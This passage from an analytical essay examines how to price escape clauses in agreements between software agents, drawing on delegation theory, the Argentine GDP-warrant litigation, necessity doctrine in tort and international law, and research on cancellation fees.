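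Here the agents can avoid forgeries by lowering the exit price as the reading rises, from 3 at a load of 90% to zero at 96%. An agent at 92% then pays a price of 2 instead of spending 2 on a forgery, so if the price is burnt (paid to no one), the clause still yields 0.41. If agent A can pay agent B instead, nothing is wasted and the clause yields 0.5.

### When burning is worth it

Whether a residual price is worth charging depends on the alternatives. In the example, if hardship occurs in a share *p* of periods, forbidding suspension is worth 0 and allowing it freely is worth 7*p* − 2. A burnt price of 3 deters false claims and makes the clause worth 2*p*. The price is therefore the best option as long as hardship occurs in fewer than 40% of periods. Its advantage is greatest when hardship occurs in two out of seven periods, the point at which forbidding and allowing suspension are equally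 good.

If hardship occurs in more than 40% of periods, the agents would burn so much in real emergencies that they would do better to tolerate the false claims. Evidence raises this limit to about 48% if a check and a fine lower the price to 2.14.

Burning is much less attractive when a party can choose from a range of amounts. In the earlier spending example, a manager's need is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and he always wants to spend 0.2 more than he needs. Headquarters could make him spend exactly what he needs by requiring him to waste 0.2 for every 1 he spends. He would then waste 0.1 on average, nearly seven times the loss of 0.0147 under a simple spending cap.

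Research on delegation without payments, including work by Amador and Bagwell and by Ambrus and Egorov, generally favors caps. According to Halac and Yared, its main result is that, under weak conditions, the best rule lets the better-informed party choose freely below a threshold. In *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006) study someone who expects to be tempted to overspend but will also learn more about his needs. His best plan always includes a minimum level of saving, and the paper gives the exact conditions under which the plan needs nothing else.

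Amador and colleagues found an exception in a version with three possible levels of need, where destroying value is optimal if the middle level is neither too rare nor too common. An all-or-nothing choice like agent A's is another exception, because a cap could only forbid suspension entirely or always allow it. If agent A could reduce its service a little without stopping it, a small free allowance might replace much of the price.

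### Argentina's growth figures

A dispute over Argentine debt shows what happens when the party that benefits from a measurement also produces it. Argentina restructured its debt after defaulting in 2001, and in 2005 and 2010 it gave creditors securities linked to its gross domestic product (GDP). The securities paid out for a year only if GDP exceeded the level in a table and grew faster than the table implied, and total payments were capped over their lifetime. Argentina owed nothing on them in a weak year, so the conditions worked like an escape clause triggered by a measurement.

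This caused little trouble for several years. According to the High Court's judgment in *Palladian Partners & Ors v The Republic of Argentina & Another* (2023), Argentina paid about $10 billion in total. It paid nothing for 2009 and 2012, when growth was 0.85% and 1.9%, and neither side disputed those figures.

The contract defined GDP as the figure published by INDEC, the statistics institute under Argentina's Economy Ministry. The Court of Appeal's judgment in *Palladian Partners LP & Ors v The Republic of Argentina & Anor* (2024) explains that a government chooses what to count, how to weight it, and when to update the base year, whose prices it uses. There is no "true" GDP to compare the result with. Updating the base year is good practice, but it can change measured growth considerably. Growth in 2008 was 6.76% at 1993 prices and would have been 3.10% at 2004 prices.

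INDEC made this switch for the 2013 figures. Growth was 2.93%. Argentina compared this with a benchmark of 3.22% and paid nothing. That gap of 0.29 percentage points determined whether it owed about 1.3 billion euros. INDEC also had fourth-quarter figures at the old prices but never published them.

The investors who sued argued, as an alternative claim, that Argentina had acted in bad faith. The English courts never ruled on this, and the High Court judge thought a ruling undesirable when he could decide the case without one. There was also an innocent explanation, since the International Monetary Fund had been pressing Argentina to replace its old method, which the Fund thought overstated GDP, and the new survey results arrived only in late 2013.

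For the design of an escape clause, this uncertainty matters more than the answer. An outsider could hardly tell a convenient update from an honest one, so the chance of detection was low, and Argentina lost little by choosing when to update. With *q* and *m* both small, the formula puts the price close to the full temptation, but the securities charged no such price.

The courts decided the case on the wording of the contract. They held that Argentina had to adjust the benchmark every year, so that a payment fell due at the new prices if and only if it would have fallen due at 1993 prices. Argentina had argued for a single adjustment, which the investors said would give it control over the size of its payments and invite manipulation. Under the courts' reading, updating the base year can no longer cancel a payment, so it hardly matters whether anyone can detect the motive for the update.

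The drawback is that payments now depend on an outdated measure until the securities expire. Both sides' experts agreed that a newer base year gives a better estimate of GDP. But in 2004, economists advising the US president had suggested that governments keep the old series going for such contracts, so there was precedent for accepting a less accurate figure in return for a more dependable one. Agents A and B face a similar trade-off. The outside reading described earlier was sometimes wrong, but agent A couldn't alter it, and it made the clause worth 0.31. With a perfectly accurate meter that agent A could falsify for less than 1.1, the clause would be worth less.

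Courts can also read the same words differently. MDZ's *Argentina perdió en Reino Unido y podría enfrentar embargos* reports that a New York judge sided with Argentina in a parallel case, which was on appeal in May 2026. The English judgment against Argentina became final in October 2024, when the UK Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

Even after the method was fixed, Argentina still did the calculation. The court ordered it to produce GDP figures at 1993 prices for later years. In March 2026, the investors went back to court, alleging that the new series starts 12.5% below the level the court had found for 2013. The *Statement from the Holders of Argentine EUR-denominated GDP Warrants* (2026), issued by their lawyers, Quinn Emanuel, puts the new claim at about 1.58 billion euros.

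By the lawyers' count, about 1.6 billion euros was still outstanding on the original judgment. La Nación's *La Justicia británica ordena a la Argentina revelar activos* reports that the investors had collected only 313 million euros, from a guarantee that Argentina had deposited to appeal. In July 2026, according to El Cronista's *La deuda que quedó afuera del programa financiero*, the government's financing plan for 2026 and 2027 still did not provide for paying the rest.

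A fine deters false claims only to the extent that someone can collect it. If agent B's check exposes 30% of false claims, a fine of 7 would make a free escape clause safe, provided agent B could collect it in full. If agent B can collect only a deposit of 2, a false claim earns agent A 0.7 × 3 − 0.3 × 2 = 1.5 on average, so the agents still need an exit price of 2.14.

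## Real emergencies that the agent caused or was built to have

Agents A and B may still need an exit price even if A's log is genuine and B can collect every fine, because a log can show that the server failed but not that A could have prevented it.

### Precautions that nobody takes

Suppose agent A can take a precaution, such as keeping a spare server, that costs it 0.4 a period and cuts the chance of hardship from 0.3 to 0.1. As before, agent A loses 10 if it complies in an emergency, and agent B loses 5 from a suspension.

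If agent A can suspend for free whenever it proves hardship, it loses nothing in an emergency, so it skips the precaution. Agent B then loses 1.5 a period on average. Each suspension is justified when it happens, but agent A could have given up 0.4 a period to prevent two-thirds of the emergencies and save agent B 1.0 a period.

The agents would do better with no escape clause. Agent A would then take the precaution to protect itself, and the total cost would be 1.4 a period.

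A burnt price on proven exits also gives agent A a reason to be careful. The precaution costs 0.4 per period and prevents one emergency every five periods, so a price of 0.4/0.2 = 2 makes it worthwhile. The total cost per period is then 1.1, with 0.4 for the precaution, 0.2 in burnt payments and 0.5 for agent B's loss.

| Arrangement | Precaution taken? | Cost to A | Cost to B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
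| No escape clause | Yes | 1.4 | 0 | 1.4 |
| Free exit on proof of hardship | No | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Burnt price of 3, no proof | Yes | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| Burnt price of 2 and proof of hardship | Yes | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| Compensation of 5 paid to B, no proof | Yes | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Free exit on proof of hardship and precaution | Yes | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

The burnt price of 3 that deters false claims also gives agents a reason to take care. Proof lets them lower the price to 2, which saves 0.1 a period. If they drop it entirely because proof has made false claims impossible, they end up 0.3 worse off than if they had never used proof. The remaining price has to be the larger of the amounts needed for honesty and for care, so better evidence can't usefully lower it below 2 here.

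Burning money to encourage care makes sense only if the precaution is cheap. If the precaution cost 0.8 a period, the price would have to be 4 and the total cost would be 1.7, so the agents would do better to tolerate the carelessness, which costs 1.5. Compensation doesn't have this limit. If agent A pays agent B 5 for each suspension, agent A takes every precaution that costs less than it saves agent B. The payment should be a fixed sum, because if agent A covered whatever agent B lost, agent B would have no reason to keep a backup supplier.

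Agent A could also cause an emergency on purpose by overloading its own server. If this costs it 1 and it gains the usual 3 from suspending in an ordinary period, the price has to be at least 2, just as it would if agent A could forge the log for 1.

### Paying for the dock or losing the excuse

Courts have dealt with a similar problem involving boats. *Economic "Necessity" in International Law* (Sykes, 2015) compares two American cases in which a boat owner tied up at someone else's dock during a storm. In *Ploof v. Putnam* (1908), the dock owner's servant cast the boat adrift, and the court held the dock owner liable. In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation* (1910), the boat stayed and damaged the dock, and its owner had to pay for the damage. A party in an emergency may therefore use another's property but has to compensate the owner. Because he will have to pay, the boat owner considers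 possible damage to the dock both when he decides whether to sail in bad weather and when he decides whether to tie up, so no judge has to work out whether he should have stayed in port.

The alternative is to deny the excuse to a party that caused the emergency. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body that codifies international law, took this approach in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. Article 25 lets a state plead necessity only when breaking its obligation is the only way to protect an essential interest against a grave and imminent danger. The state loses the plea if it "has contributed to the situation of necessity". Similarly, contract law doesn't excuse a party because of an impossibility that it created.

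In the example, this means the clause opens only if agent A proves both the hardship and the precaution. Agent A then takes the precaution, because otherwise it would have to comply through three emergencies in every ten periods. The total cost without a price is 0.9, which is as good as the result with compensation.

This works for a precaution that leaves a record, such as a contract for a spare server. Careful maintenance is harder to prove, so a reviewer may wrongly blame a careful agent. Agent A then has to comply and loses 10, which is 5 more than agent B would have lost from the suspension. A burnt price of 2 is better if the reviewer makes this mistake in more than 40% of emergencies.

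The rule is also harsh when the agent really was careless. Sykes suspects that the court in *Ploof* would have sided with the boat owner even if he had been foolish to go out, because the alternative was to let people drown. If agent B refuses to excuse a careless agent A, agent A has to comply, which costs it 10 and saves agent B only 5. People could renegotiate, with agent A paying agent B perhaps 7 to be released. Two programs that can't depart from their code couldn't do this, so agent A would have to comply at a net loss of 5 to the pair.

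### A crisis that everyone could see

Argentina's economic collapse in 2001 tested the rule against self-made emergencies. In the 1990s, foreign investors bought into privatized utilities on the understanding that they could charge in dollars and raise prices with US inflation. During the crisis, the government converted these prices into pesos one to one. By 2002 a dollar bought about four pesos, so investors received roughly a quarter of what they had been promised. They brought claims under investment treaties, and Argentina pleaded necessity.

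The crisis was clearly real. Sykes says that outsiders can generally verify fiscal and currency crises. *On the Necessity of Necessity Measures*, a reply to Sykes, agrees, and adds that a government's claim of emergency is credible if the government has imposed hardship on its own population as well as on foreigners. That hardship works somewhat like a burnt price, since a government without an emergency would have little reason to bear it, but it doesn't show who caused the emergency.

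Many arbitrators rejected Argentina's plea of necessity because the country had contributed to the crisis, while others found its contribution too small to matter. *Between Scylla and Charybdis* discusses four cases in which tribunals found that Argentina's measures had broken its commitments. The plea succeeded in only one of them, brought by the energy company LG&E.

Investors had asked for dollar prices because they feared that Argentina would borrow too much and print money, as it had before. Sykes finds it jarring that they might lose their protection because what they feared had happened. Similarly, if agent B signed mainly to protect itself from agent A's poor maintenance, a free escape clause for outages would undo the agreement.

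But Sykes also doubts that the threat of losing the plea makes governments more careful, since the officials who run up the debts don't bear most of the cost. A price on escape clauses has the same weakness, because it encourages precautions only if whoever decides on them pays it. If agent A's owner pays the price but its developer decides how much spare capacity it has, the owner has to pass the cost on to the developer for the price to work.

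Article 25 also requires that breaking the obligation was the only way out. To decide this for Argentina, arbitrators would have had to compare different taxes, monetary policies and loans from the International Monetary Fund, which Sykes thinks they are poorly equipped to do. Agent A may have alternatives too. Suppose it could get through an emergency by renting a replacement server for 4. If exit were free, it would suspend instead, causing agent B a loss of 5, and it would still do so at a burnt price of 2. If it owed agent B compensation of 5, it would rent the server, and no reviewer would need to know that the server was available.

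Sykes therefore favors compensation even in real emergencies. A state that can't pay its bills can't compensate anyone immediately, so his proposal lets the state pay later and without market interest, according to Alvarez Jimenez's summary in *Advancing Doctrine through Devil's Advocacy*. Agent A could likewise pay after the emergency. Even if it valued a later payment of 5 at only 4 today, it would still find the precaution worthwhile.

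One argument against making a party pay for a proven emergency is that it has already suffered a loss. Courts have excused farmers from delivering crops that failed, which shares the loss with buyers, who may be better able to bear it. But farmers then have less reason to store water or use pesticides. A partial payment is a compromise. If agent A pays agent B 2 for each suspension, agent A still takes the precaution, and agent B bears more than half of the loss from each emergency.

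The party may also be acting for someone else's benefit. The law protects officials who destroy a house to stop a fire from spreading, because they would hesitate if they had to pay for it themselves. An agent that suspends its service to keep a fault from reaching other customers is in a similar position. If the suspension saves those customers 9 and agent A only 1, a price of 2 makes agent A keep running.

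### Agents built to find compliance costly

Suppose an escape clause opens whenever agent A proves that it would lose more than 5 by complying. If agent A's code contains the formula for this loss, agent B can read the formula and confirm by attestation that agent A is running it, but agent A's owner chose the formula.

Economists have studied a similar choice by company owners, called strategic delegation. John Vickers wrote about it in 1985. In *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, Fershtman and Judd (1987) analyzed two firms whose owners care only about profit but can pay their managers for a mixture of profit and sales. The managers learn each other's incentives and then decide how much to produce. A manager whose pay depends partly on sales acts as if production were cheaper than it is, so he produces more. The rival manager expects this and produces less, because otherwise the price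 would fall too far.

For example, suppose the price is 10 minus the total output and each unit costs 4 to make. If both managers maximize profit, each firm produces 2 units and earns 4. If one owner instead rewards sales just enough for his manager to act as if units cost 2.5, that manager produces 3 units and the rival cuts back to 1.5. The first firm's profit rises to 4.5 and the rival's falls to 2.25. But if both owners choose their incentives this way, each firm earns only 2.88.

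Anyone who read the first manager's contract would correctly conclude that he wants sales, but not that his owner does. The owner also benefits when the rival reads it, because the rival holds back only if he knows the manager's incentives. Fershtman and Judd note that each owner wants its manager's incentives to be common knowledge, and suggest that rivals would learn them through repeated play. An AI agent that can show its code could reveal its incentives before the first round.

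The owner of agent A could therefore write an agent that counts every delivery as a loss of 10, when the owner loses only 3 on a delivery in an ordinary period. The code, the attestation and even perfectly faithful reasoning would all show that the agent is in hardship by its own measure. The agent would suspend in every period, and the clause would lose 1.3 a period, the same as a free clause that nobody checks. Better forgery detection wouldn't help, because nothing has been forged.

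A price does help, but only if it takes something the owner values, such as money or access to agent B's database. An agent that counts compliance as a loss of 10 would willingly pay 3 to avoid it, but its owner would be paying 3 to save 3 in every ordinary period and so would have no reason to build such an agent. Deducting points from the agent's own score would not deter the owner.

The owner gains from this design only because the clause depends on the agent's preferences. In the earlier game between programs, an agent that always suspended would lose access to the database, leaving its owner at −3 instead of 0. Agent B creates the incentive for this design by agreeing to excuse whatever the agent finds costly.

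### Counting only outside events

One possible response is to ignore agent A's preferences and let it use the clause only for events in the world, such as an outage at the hosting company. An owner can't cause an outage by giving its agent a strong dislike of deliveries.

Trade law gives this reply some support. GATT's Article XXI lets governments set aside their obligations for security reasons connected with nuclear materials, arms, war or other international emergencies. Sykes, writing before the disputes over steel tariffs, found that it had caused little trouble, even though governments judge for themselves what is necessary. He attributed this partly to the listed circumstances being narrow and observable. In 1975 Sweden restricted footwear imports, claiming that it needed a domestic shoe industry for its security. Other members criticized this heavily, and Sweden withdrew the restrictions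 within two years.

The owner may still influence how often an outside event disrupts the agent, because the owner decides how exposed the agent is to it. Suppose the owner picks a cheap hosting company whose servers fail in three periods out of ten over a reliable one whose servers fail in one. Agent A causes none of the outages and can prove every one, but agent B loses 1.5 a period, as it did when agent A skipped the precaution. Pelc found that GATT members asked whether the cause of an emergency was outside the government's control. Each outage here has a cause outside the owner's control, but the owner could have had fewer outages by choosing the reliable company.

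The agents could tie the clause to an event that the owner can't influence even through its choice of hosting company, such as an outage affecting most hosting companies in the region. The owner then has a reason to choose a reliable company, because a failure at its own host alone doesn't excuse agent A. But the clause also gives no relief in other emergencies that affect only agent A. For the cost of compliance, the agents could use a public figure, such as the market price of renting a server that day, instead of agent A's own valuation.

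This would largely remove the problem of agents built to suffer. It would also exclude every hardship that no event or public figure reveals.

### A better offer elsewhere

Complying can be costly for agent A because it has something better to do. If another customer offers 10 for a day of its computing power and agent B would lose 5 from the interruption, agent A is in hardship by the usual definition, although nothing has gone wrong. *Flexibility Versus Security in Agency Contracts with Moral Hazard* (Bozzoli and Pommey, 2026) gives the example of Disney, which granted Netflix streaming rights in 2016 and withdrew its content three years later to start its own service. The value of that opportunity was based on Disney's own forecast.

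Bozzoli and Pommey study a client who hires a contractor for a project. After the contractor has done his work, but before the result is known, the client learns how much an alternative is worth and can cancel the project to pursue it. If both sides can verify the value of the alternative, the best contract has no cancellation fee and lets the client cancel when the alternative is worth more than the project.

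The fee can return when only the client knows the value. Suppose the project is worth 5 on average and the alternative 4, with small values more common than large ones (an exponential distribution). The contractor works only if his completion pay averages at least 1, counting canceled projects as zero. If the client canceled only when the alternative was worth more than 5, 29% of projects would be canceled, and the contractor would need 1.40 for each completed one.

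But the client saves that 1.40 by canceling, so it would also cancel for alternatives worth slightly less than 5. The contractor foresees this and demands more for each completed project, which makes canceling even more attractive. With no fee, the client cancels whenever the alternative is worth more than about 3.17, or 45% of the time. A fee of 1.40, paid to the contractor on cancellation, offsets the saving and restores the efficient rule, and nobody has to verify the alternative.

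The client may not choose that fee, because in this example it raises the total value by 0.16 but leaves the client 0.24 worse off and the contractor 0.40 better off. Bozzoli and Pommey conclude that the best legal minimum fee is always above zero. Such a law works only when clients cancel too often, because some clients already choose fees that keep poor projects going too long. If the project in the example were worth 4 instead of 5, the client would offer a fee of about 0.77, since the contractor would otherwise expect even more cancellations.

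Agents A and B are in a similar position when agent A's reason for leaving the deal is a better offer. Agent A could show agent B a signed offer from the other customer, but a friendly customer could sign an inflated one. Agent A may also have no offer to show, because it expects to earn more by using the computers itself. If the escape clause has a price, agent B can infer the value of the alternative from whether agent A pays, which is screening again.

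This time it matters who receives the price. Suppose the value of agent A's best alternative is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10 in each period, and agent B loses 5 whenever agent A suspends. If agent A must pay agent B 5 to suspend, it does so only for alternatives worth more than 5, and the clause is worth 1.25 a period to the two agents together. A free clause is worth nothing, because agent A always suspends and gains 5 on average, which agent B's loss cancels. A burnt price, which agent A pays but nobody receives, is worse than no clause if it is below 10. At a burnt price of 5, agent A gains 2.5 on average from each suspension after paying, while agent B loses 5, so the clause loses 1.25 a period. Agents that can't pay each other should therefore leave this kind of hardship out of the clause.

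They might instead leave the terms open until agent A asks for relief. Sweden's electricity law does this for network companies, which can ask the regulator to raise the cap on their revenue if circumstances justify it. The regulator has to offer a new cap but is largely free to choose it. Tangerås and Gick (2023), in *Contracting with endogenously incomplete commitment*, model such a clause for a company whose costs nobody else can verify. The regulator learns about the costs only from the company's reports and can use them in its next offer, so companies with high costs sometimes understate them. When there are many possible cost levels, a clause that asks for hardly any detail does nearly as well as a precise one. If agent B can't check the value of agent A's alternative, agent B has little to gain from asking for a detailed account of it.
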